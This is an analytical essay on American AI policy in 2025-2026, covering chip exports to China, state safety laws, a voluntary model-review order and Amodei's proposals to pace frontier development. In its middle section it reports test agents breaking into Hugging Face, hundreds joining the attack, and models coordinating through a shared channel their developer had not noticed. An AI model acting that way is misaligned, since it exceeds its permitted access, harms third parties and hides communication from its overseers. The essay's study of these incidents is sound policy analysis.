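Nvidia and David Sacks also wanted America to win, but they defined winning differently from the safety advocates. For Sacks, it means that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", Transformer reports. He thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. Sacks could therefore count sales of millions of advanced chips to China as a gain, while Amodei saw that many chips in China as a grave danger.

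Much of this dispute, like Ding's objections to Anthropic's 2028 paper, stems from disagreement about how soon powerful AI will arrive. Officials who dismissed talk of imminent AGI, such as Sriram Krishnan, could agree with Amodei that America had to win but disagree that chip controls were the way to do it.

Feith's reply doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. He says America's share of the Chinese chip market is the wrong measure, because the technology stack also includes cloud services, models and applications. Chinese companies with good American chips could train better models, build stronger cloud businesses, and take customers from American companies in the rest of the world.

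Nvidia's side can cite a precedent from the satellite industry. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a politician who voted in 1998 to treat commercial satellites as munitions recalls that foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He fears the same will happen with AI chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 of them in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

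The satellite example is a fair warning about controls in general. The Huawei figures are weaker evidence, because Huawei grew while Washington was loosening its controls, allowing H20 sales from July 2025 and H200 sales from the winter. Huawei also grew partly because Beijing was pushing Chinese companies to buy domestic chips.

### The H200 sales

In December 2025, after meeting Xi Jinping, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Under the rule the Commerce Department published on 15 January 2026, officials would judge applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China couldn't exceed half the number sold to American customers for use in the United States, independent testers in the United States had to check the chips, and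 the government would charge a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the country. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", which was Sacks's argument.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos that month, Amodei said of the chip sales, "I think this is crazy," and compared them to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO says selling advanced AI chips to China is ‘crazy’*. He said the chip embargo was holding China back and that selling the H200 would have "incredible national security implications", but the administration kept the rule.

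Few of the chips reached China at first. On 14 July 2026, Kessler told Congress there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). American caution doesn't seem to be the main reason. The Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that the two manufacturers had asked to sell. An H200 has about as much computing power as an H100, so if all the approved chips had arrived, they would have increased China's total computing power by nearly half from its level at the end of 2025.

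Beijing was restricting imports to encourage the use of Chinese processors. Feith suggests that some Chinese officials wanted to force companies to rely on Huawei, while others may have been holding out for Blackwells, or may already have had better chips through smugglers and rented data centres. Beijing's restrictions therefore gave the advocates much of the result that the American government had refused them.

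It is unclear how many chips arrived later. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of sales to China in the three months to 25 October, but this covered several licensed products. Financial Express cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. If the sales figure included all of them, they would have sold for at most $4,000 each on average, far below the price of an H200, so Nvidia may not have counted most of them as sales in that quarter. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the H200 and its other licensed chips of that generation to China, but didn't explain why.

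### Tighter controls in late 2026

The advocates did much better in the last two months of 2026. On 16 November the Commerce Department released a rule against renting large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China, wherever the data centre is. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also cover chips already installed abroad, if a data centre later uses them for Chinese customers. The rule also requires licences for some chip exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, and formally repeals the diffusion rule.

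The department that runs the chip controls doesn't seem to have wanted this rule. It announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign of a split within the government. The department had previously told companies that its rules didn't cover rented computing power and had supported a bill to give it authority over it, so the new rule may be challenged in court. The rule still addresses a weakness in the controls that Anthropic had been pointing out for a year.

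Four days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the proper restrictions were now in place and that no more were needed. Congress disagreed. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to add three bills to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's unnamed sources:

- **The AI OVERWATCH Act** would ban sales of Blackwell-level chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres.
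- **The MATCH Act** would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, and would impose American controls on their companies if negotiations failed.
- **The Chip Security Act** would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad, so that officials could tell if smugglers had moved them.

Amodei had endorsed the first two in June as "a good first step". Neither was law by early December, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Negotiators had also softened MATCH so that equipment makers could service restricted machines in China with American permission. An earlier version had banned such servicing.

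Even if all three pass, OVERWATCH seems to leave the January decision standing. It bans chips a generation newer than the H200, and Trump had already said China shouldn't have those newer chips. Putting that position into law would still have some value, because a president can quickly reverse his own policy but can't repeal a law. Feith says the bill would also make the Commerce Department notify Congress before approving sensitive sales. But the bill wouldn't stop officials from approving the sales that Amodei had called crazy.

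Washington did less about distillation. The White House published a memo on it in April 2026, two months after Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of it. By June, Feith says, the administration had taken no action to counter it. A bill then before the Senate would have identified the foreign companies responsible and shared information about them with American developers. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic put the lead at six to nine months and said it could have been "a year to 18 months" without distillation. Most of the defence was still coming from the companies, which Chhabra said were closing "on the order of millions of accounts per week".

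### The Action Plan and state safety laws

The administration had set out its position on chips and safety in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. Feith says the plan called for denying advanced computing power to adversaries and tightening controls on chipmaking equipment. According to Transformer, it also called for removing regulatory barriers and discouraging states from regulating AI. Both parts served the aim of "global dominance". Anthropic could fairly say that the plan reflected much of its advice, but the administration had accepted the goal of beating China and not the argument that American companies should be more careful.

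Some supporters of chip controls see no conflict between strict export controls and light regulation at home. Feith told senators that the two are perfectly compatible, because free enterprise has never required a country to sell its most sensitive technology to an enemy. He is right that the policies are consistent. This is a problem for safety advocates, because someone can give them everything they want on chips, for the reasons they gave, and still oppose every safety rule.

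Supporters of safety rules had more success in the states. Amodei says Anthropic helped pass what he calls transparency laws: California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act in 2025, and Illinois's SB 315 in early 2026. He argued that these laws would let the public and scientists see risks as they emerged and use that evidence to design better laws later, but he didn't claim that they would help America beat China.

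Their opponents did cite competition with China. Besides the Meta-funded group that warned against a patchwork of state laws, they included Leading the Future, a political fund that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched in August 2025. Transformer reports that the fund raised over $100 million and opposed policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

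The attempts to override the states mostly failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were still regulating AI.

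The pressure may have had some effect. In May 2026, while Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department were suing over Colorado's 2024 AI law, the state replaced it with a weaker one based on giving notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes a privacy group's complaint that the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements". But the 2024 law was mainly about discrimination, and the three transparency laws were still in place.

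A federal law might replace parts of these state laws. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. A safety group said the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill they introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, covers only developers of the largest models and deals with risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. As introduced, it would have stopped states from adding new duties in those three areas. In November, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan's office published a summary of a revised version that would let stronger state laws stand.

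That month the National Governors Association used the race argument in favor of safety. It said the United States "will not win the AI technological race" if the public doesn't trust AI to be safe, according to Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026). Chhabra had made a similar point to the Senate about foreign customers, and the governors from both parties who led the work seem to have found the argument useful. Obernolte still hoped Congress would pass the bill by the end of the year.

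### The order that Trump postponed

The China argument worked against a safety measure most clearly in May 2026. The ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview to find software flaws had alarmed banks and officials, and the White House drafted an executive order in response. Under the draft, developers could voluntarily give the government their most capable models between 14 and 90 days before release, so that agencies could check them for dangers to critical infrastructure and national security. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026) points out that this resembled part of Biden's revoked order, although Biden's version was compulsory.

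Trump called off the signing on 21 May, a few hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that America was leading China and that he didn't want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead" (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*). Politico's *White House yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* cites unnamed officials as saying that Sacks had told Trump government reviews would slow innovation and hurt America in its race with China. Sacks had left his White House post by then. Semafor reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also lobbied against the order, and that OpenAI had supported it.

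Their objection was weak because the scheme was voluntary and the order's opponents confused a delay in selling a model with a delay in building one. Companies could keep developing new models while the government examined a finished one. By ChinaTalk's reasoning, described earlier, holding back a release for a month or two barely reduces America's true lead, if at all.

Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June, without a ceremony. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Sacks had secured a 30-day review period and kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted it to be compulsory. The order says that its section on AI models doesn't authorise any mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing them. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House stressed it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models".

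The signed order was still more than advocates had won from this administration on safety in the previous 16 months. But it mainly addressed hacking, by giving the government a chance to find dangerous cyber capabilities before criminals or foreign spies could use them. It gave the government no power to stop a company from releasing a model that its developers might not be able to control.

### Why the advocates asked for so little

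Later in June, Amodei wrote in his essay on policy that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had concentrated on transparency laws, chip controls and data about jobs because these would help people see what was coming and keep options open. "These are not enough," he wrote, "but they have felt like all that was possible."

He gave two reasons. The first was that few policymakers believed AI would soon change everything, so it was hard to persuade them to do more than leave companies alone. The second was that nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might miss the most important risks and impose useless paperwork. He says the second reason gave him mixed feelings about California's SB 1047 in 2024. He had learned from Anthropic's own safety policy that requirements of little value could take up 95% of the effort of complying.

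Anthropic's caution was partly a concession to Washington, but in 2024 Amodei also wasn't sure that strict rules would work, even if he could get them. That is a respectable reason for caution, but it makes the phrase "all that was possible" a little misleading, because advocates didn't fully want some of what they failed to get.

The most influential advocates asked for so little that it is also hard to tell what was possible. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 supports Amodei's view that stronger laws would have failed. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote suggests the industry faced more resistance than he implies, although it is much easier to stop Congress from banning state laws than to get it to pass a new law.

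By June 2026 he thought the situation had changed, and he wanted compulsory tests by outside experts and for the government to be able to block dangerous models, as aviation regulators can with aircraft. He said Mythos had made the dangers undeniable and that a public backlash had made politicians unusually willing to act. He supported tighter chip controls in the same essay, but didn't claim that years of arguing about China had created this opportunity.

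### What else could explain the results

The record can't show what caused these decisions, because nobody can observe what Washington would have done if the advocates had never talked about China. Others were also making the argument. Politicians of both parties had wanted to hold back Chinese technology for years, and might have passed the same chip measures without help from people worried about catastrophic risk. Some comparisons narrow the possible explanations.

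Banks championed both the GAIN AI Act and OVERWATCH, which aimed to keep advanced chips from China, and Nvidia opposed such limits throughout. GAIN was dropped from the 2025 defence bill, but negotiators accepted OVERWATCH for the 2026 one. The China argument was much the same in both years, so it can't by itself explain the different results.

The Senate put all three bills in its version of the defence bill after months of work by members of both parties. Two later events probably helped the bills survive the final negotiations. In November 2026 Huang briefly resigned after admitting to affairs, including one with an executive at Megaspeed, the Singaporean company already suspected of diverting chips. American intelligence reportedly identified her as a Chinese spy, which Beijing called unfounded. Democrats had also just won control of Congress, and their leader in the House promised to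 fight for the bills. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) describes growing momentum after both events.

Trade talks with China also affected export controls. In 2025 the Commerce Department extended its restrictions to companies at least half-owned by a firm on its blacklist, then shelved the rule after Beijing threatened retaliation, according to Feith. Trump approved the H200 sales after meeting Xi. If the administration dropped controls whenever they got in the way of a deal, its decisions may have depended more on the state of the negotiations than on how persuasive Anthropic was.

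The Trump administration seems to have acted on safety more because of a frightening demonstration than because of the argument about competition. For more than a year after DeepSeek's R1, advocates told the administration that testing and security would help America compete, but it ordered no reviews of new models before release. It drafted an order for such reviews within weeks of seeing what Mythos could do. Anthropic's reputation for being tough on China may have made officials more willing to believe its warnings, but OpenAI supported the order too, and banks had their own reasons to worry.

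The states offer the best comparison, though an imperfect one. Three passed transparency laws that the best-known advocate of beating China justified without mentioning China, while his federal proposals, which relied heavily on beating China, produced a voluntary scheme. The argument doesn't explain all of the difference, because state politicians have less responsibility for foreign policy, and California and New York are far more willing to regulate than a Republican White House. But the state laws show that advocates could win safety legislation without appealing to a race with China, at least outside Washington.

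## What happened when the same advocates asked for a slowdown

In the second half of 2026, people who had argued for staying ahead of China asked American companies to slow down. The response to that request is the closest thing to a direct test of whether their years of talking about China had earned them a hearing on safety. Trump's trade negotiations with Beijing and a run of alarming incidents in the AI industry could also have affected the response.

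Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other AI companies acted first, signing a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" in July. They wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to address new risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). They wanted the ability to slow down later, which is a much smaller request than a slowdown.

The same month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, adds that OpenAI had spent months training models that shared what amounted to a message board, and noticed this only after the attack.

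### Why Amodei changed his mind

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. In January 2025 he had presented this process as a way for the leading country to make its lead permanent. He now thought it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems, and that companies should pursue it very carefully, "if at all".

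His other reason was the attack on Hugging Face. It did little damage, but he thought a more capable swarm with the same faults could have been catastrophic. He feared that within six to 12 months such a swarm might take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic had experienced similar but less severe incidents. He wanted every leading company to behave as if the attack had happened to it.

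He still thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so studying their faults would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 had plenty of faults worth studying. He wrote that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

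This is roughly the demonstration of danger he had asked for in February 2025, when he told ChinaTalk he expected to learn a lot within 12 to 18 months. The attack came 17 months later. He had also been open to an agreement with Beijing, though he doubted one would work. The demonstration persuaded him, but he had wanted one strong enough to persuade two governments.

### The three steps

Amodei proposed starting with evaluators from outside organisations such as METR, who would work inside each leading company with nearly the same access as its employees. They would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and he asked governments to make other companies match it. Without such evaluators, nobody could tell whether a company that had promised to slow down was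 doing so.

Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. He warned that some useful kinds of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law discourages rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Last, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. The steps didn't have to happen strictly in that order.

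He said pacing means giving companies enough time to make their models safe and having outsiders confirm that they did. He specified that it doesn't mean halting training or technical progress.

### How far the plan depends on the American lead

Amodei didn't soften his position on China. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he asked policymakers not to sell China advanced AI chips, to crack down on smuggling, and to stop "unauthorized distillation by companies in authoritarian countries". He wanted democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes him predicting that these measures, if done well, would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

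The plan needs that wider lead. Amodei accepted that democracies can't slow down by more than their lead, which is four to ten months by most estimates, but he hoped to gain a year or two.

To illustrate the size of the problem, suppose American companies are 12 months of normal progress away from some dangerous level of capability, and Chinese companies are seven months behind and don't depend on American models.

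| American pace | American models reach the level after | Extra time gained | Who is ahead if China keeps its pace | Who is ahead if China slows equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 12 months | None | America, by 7 months | America, by 7 months |
| Three-quarters | 16 months | 4 months | America, by 3 months | America, by about 9 months |
| Half | 24 months | 1 year | China, by 5 months | America, by 14 months |
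| One-third | 36 months | 2 years | China, by 17 months | America, by 21 months |

On these assumptions, America can gain up to seven months alone. To gain the year or two that Amodei wanted, it would need a much larger lead or a Chinese government willing to slow down too. (The analysis in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* suggests that the true cost would be lower, because Chinese companies rely so much on American models.)

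The timing is also awkward, because Amodei feared a catastrophic swarm within six to 12 months but expected his chip measures to widen the lead over three to five years. Much of the benefit would come after the period that worried him most. Step one doesn't have this problem because evaluators can start work whatever the size of the lead.

### Support from rivals and refusal from Trump

Amodei's competitors backed him unusually quickly. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and said OpenAI would also bring in independent evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support.

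Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan. Altman matched the step that is least burdensome for a company, and Musk mentioned no particular policy. Either company would probably have been foolish to promise more on its own. As a result, the industry agreed with slowing down in principle, but no one committed to doing it.

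Trump refused to support a slowdown. He said the United States was ahead of China and had to stay there, and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to a Reuters report cited in *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026). Leavy (2026) agreed with Trump's instinct in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

The charge that a slowdown is a gift to China is correct for some slowdowns. In the example above, a country that halves its pace while its rival carries on loses first place. It doesn't if the slowdown lasts only a few months or if China joins it. Trump's slogan applies equally to all these cases. It also rests on the assumption that the winner will control what it has built, which Amodei had come to doubt.

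NDTV noted how much Trump and Amodei had in common. Trump was attacking Amodei for wanting to slow down, but both thought America had to stop China from catching up. Trump was more lenient than Amodei on some of the measures Amodei wanted. He was open to selling H200s to China, and his administration had held back from punishing Chinese companies for distillation, partly because it feared Beijing would restrict exports of rare earths used in missiles and drones. It is hard to explain why Trump let such concerns limit his efforts if he believed that whoever won AI would win everything.

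### Beijing's reply

Chinese state media also rejected the essay. The article in People's Daily, from the state-run Global Times, counted 12 mentions of China and quoted a technology commentator, Xiang Ligang, who called Amodei's rhetoric "hostile" and "groundless". Xiang thought Amodei contradicted himself by admitting that the world couldn't slow AI without China's cooperation and, in the same essay, asking for restrictions to slow China down and widen America's lead.

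Xiang's point is good, even though he made it in a newspaper that serves the Chinese government. Amodei could answer that the restrictions protect America if the talks fail, but a Chinese official would still have trouble telling Amodei's offer apart from a request to accept defeat.

The other charge was that Amodei had commercial motives. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said he wanted to protect Anthropic from Chinese open-weight models, which were competing with it on cost and performance. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen who used to work with Amodei, argued that a company whose technology seems to decide the fate of nations becomes "strategic infrastructure", which raises its valuation and makes it harder for others to enter the industry.

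Americans were saying much the same. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making a case to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. The charge about open-source AI is unfair, since Amodei had publicly opposed a ban on Chinese open models six weeks earlier. The broader suspicion that he was serving Anthropic's interests is harder to dismiss, because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. An agreed slowdown would tend to keep companies in the order they held when it began, and by September Anthropic was at or near the top.

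### Critics of the essay's logic and of its author

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that America can't simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. He asks which capabilities the lead concerns and how large it has to be. Like Ding, he doubts that a slightly better model would lead to military domination. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

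The tension he asks about is real, though Amodei can consistently fear both a Chinese victory and a loss of control. But the more likely a loss of control is, the less a month of lead is worth, and the more of its lead America should be willing to give up.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to Amodei setting the terms at all. He believes Amodei is sincere, but notes that Amodei isn't worried enough to delay going public. He argues that every proposal in Amodei's essay benefits Anthropic, and that the company could revise any that became inconvenient.

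Karpf's best argument is about the evaluators, whom Amodei compared to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He asks who would pay evaluators at Anthropic, where he has seen entry-level jobs advertised at around $400,000. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the employees beside them earn for similar work, he argues, they will eventually apply for those jobs, and if the company's own backers pay them well, they aren't independent. He thinks the arrangement would probably resemble Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, whose fraud the auditor failed to stop.

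Karpf is less fair when he says Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Amodei asked governments to require other companies to have evaluators, and two months later he proposed putting that requirement into law. But until there is such a law, Karpf's description is accurate.

### A threat that might bring China into a deal

After R1, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argued that a close contest favours cooperation. On 6 October they published *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026), which argues that China won't accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that America must be prepared to threaten China with "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. This presumably means cutting off chips and other technology that Chinese AI companies need.

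The last column of the table above shows why China might refuse an equal slowdown. If both countries halve their pace, the gap in capability stays the same, but China needs 14 months instead of seven to reach the current American level, so the American lead in time doubles. Chinese leaders who think their companies could catch up by racing would give up that chance by agreeing.

The threat of chip restrictions could lead China to accept a pacing deal. Suppose racing freely is worth 4 to China, a pacing deal 3, and racing with far fewer chips 2. China turns down the deal if it expects to race freely, but accepts it if it would otherwise have to race with far fewer chips. For the threat to work, America has to hold back or lift the worst restrictions if China agrees. Otherwise, China has nothing to gain by agreeing.

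The proposal differs most from Amodei's on this point. He wanted the restrictions in any case, and in November he described his third step as seeking coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". The controls can still work as protection, but they are a poor bargaining tool if China can't get them relaxed by making concessions.

Throttling also has risks. Kyle Chan of Brookings told NDTV that Beijing now has stronger ways to retaliate, including its controls on rare earths, and that the American AI boom relies on many Chinese components for data centres. China could restrict these supplies in return. Even a successful threat would, like the existing chip controls, push Beijing to build its own chips.

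### What the governments agreed to

The two governments did start talking about AI, and by 21 September their negotiators had discussed it during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Trump and Xi met at the White House later that week, and on 25 September the US announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for the two countries to warn each other about serious incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The dialogue's next exchange was due by November, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) and Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

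Amodei praised the incident channel, but his essay probably didn't cause it. The talks were under way within nine days of the essay's publication, and the Biden administration had held a first AI dialogue with China in 2024. Anthropic had predicted in May that safety talks would go best when America was far ahead. These talks began while America's lead was still well under a year, though they were far less ambitious than a pacing deal.

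On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. So about two weeks after rejecting the slowdown, Trump had accepted a weak version of Amodei's first step, which was supposed to make that slowdown verifiable.

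According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. This could help reduce the risk of losing control of AI, because a testing method that works on an American model may also catch a fault in a Chinese one.

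Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person taking part. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) doesn't mention any exchange of testing methods. Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

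A rule against fully autonomous warfare would remove one route to disaster, and both leaders endorsed it even during a trade dispute. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the rule will work. A person who approves an AI system's recommendation in two seconds would still technically be involved in the decision. The understanding also covers only how armies use AI, so it would not apply to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which belonged to a company running a test.

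Three days before the meeting, the US government had issued its rule against renting advanced computing power to Chinese companies. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Salib and Goldstein might have advised holding the rule back to trade later, but Bessent treated competition as separate from the military understanding. He said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

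The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes hand-holding, a brief hug and unresolved disputes over chips. The leaders expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and their trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027. By early December, neither country had promised to slow AI development.

### Amodei's second attempt

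In his November essay, Amodei turned from principles to legislation. He wanted the law to require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. He also wanted it to set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without meaningful human control, and to provide for pacing frontier AI development more generally. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by then and said it had taken first steps towards the other principles.

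He still rejected a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He said Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This promise is less reassuring in practice than in theory because the company would have to reach that conclusion about its own main product.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wanted the federal law mostly to set a minimum that states could exceed, and wanted companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they complied with it. He endorsed the three chip bills that Congress was about to add to the defence bill. When asked about China, he said that America had other ways to hold it back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

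Mowshowitz agrees with most of this but finds it inadequate. Anthropic says it leads the industry in a "race to the top", in which other companies copy its good practices. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to set that example, which encourages other companies to race to superintelligence as well as copy its practices. If the safest company's practices aren't safe enough, he thinks this does more harm than good.

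### Whether the China argument helped or hurt

On the more favourable reading, America's lead made it possible to consider the proposal. If the two countries had been level, Amodei would have been asking America to let China get ahead. Because they weren't, he could write that coordinated pacing needn't sacrifice the American lead. Alberto lists China's distance behind the leading American companies as one of three reasons the essay was so well timed. Amodei's long record on export controls also made it harder to accuse him of being naive about Beijing.

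This argument has some merit, but the size of the lead doesn't explain why he spoke when he did. In February 2025 he had imagined using six months of a two-year lead. In July 2026 his own company estimated the lead at only six to nine months, but he still asked for a slowdown. Both of his stated reasons for changing his mind concern how dangerous AI had become. This suggests that evidence of danger mattered more to him than the size of the lead.

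On the less favourable reading, the advocates' years of arguing that America must beat China gave Trump his reply to Amodei. That reply was close to the argument that Amodei had called "absolutely correct" in 2025. Amodei still accepted most of its premises in his September essay, where he described a Chinese lead as a grave danger and wanted the American lead to be as large as possible. The two therefore disagreed about how many months America could spare, and nobody can measure the lead well enough to settle that. A president who opposes any delay can cite Amodei's warnings about China while rejecting the slowdown.

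Trump and David Sacks would very likely have given the same answer if Amodei had never written about China. Trump had called off a voluntary testing order in May to protect the American lead, and Sacks had been making the argument since January 2025. But Amodei's essays made that answer harder to rebut, especially for him. Someone who had always put loss of control first could have told Trump that nobody wins if the winner can't control its AI. By September Amodei could make this argument too, but he had to make it while asking for help to win.

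The race argument also did damage in Beijing, where no such defence applies. Chinese commentators quoted Amodei's words about widening the American lead as proof that his offer of cooperation was insincere. The plan's final step depended on persuading the Chinese government, which he had described in those same words as a grave danger.
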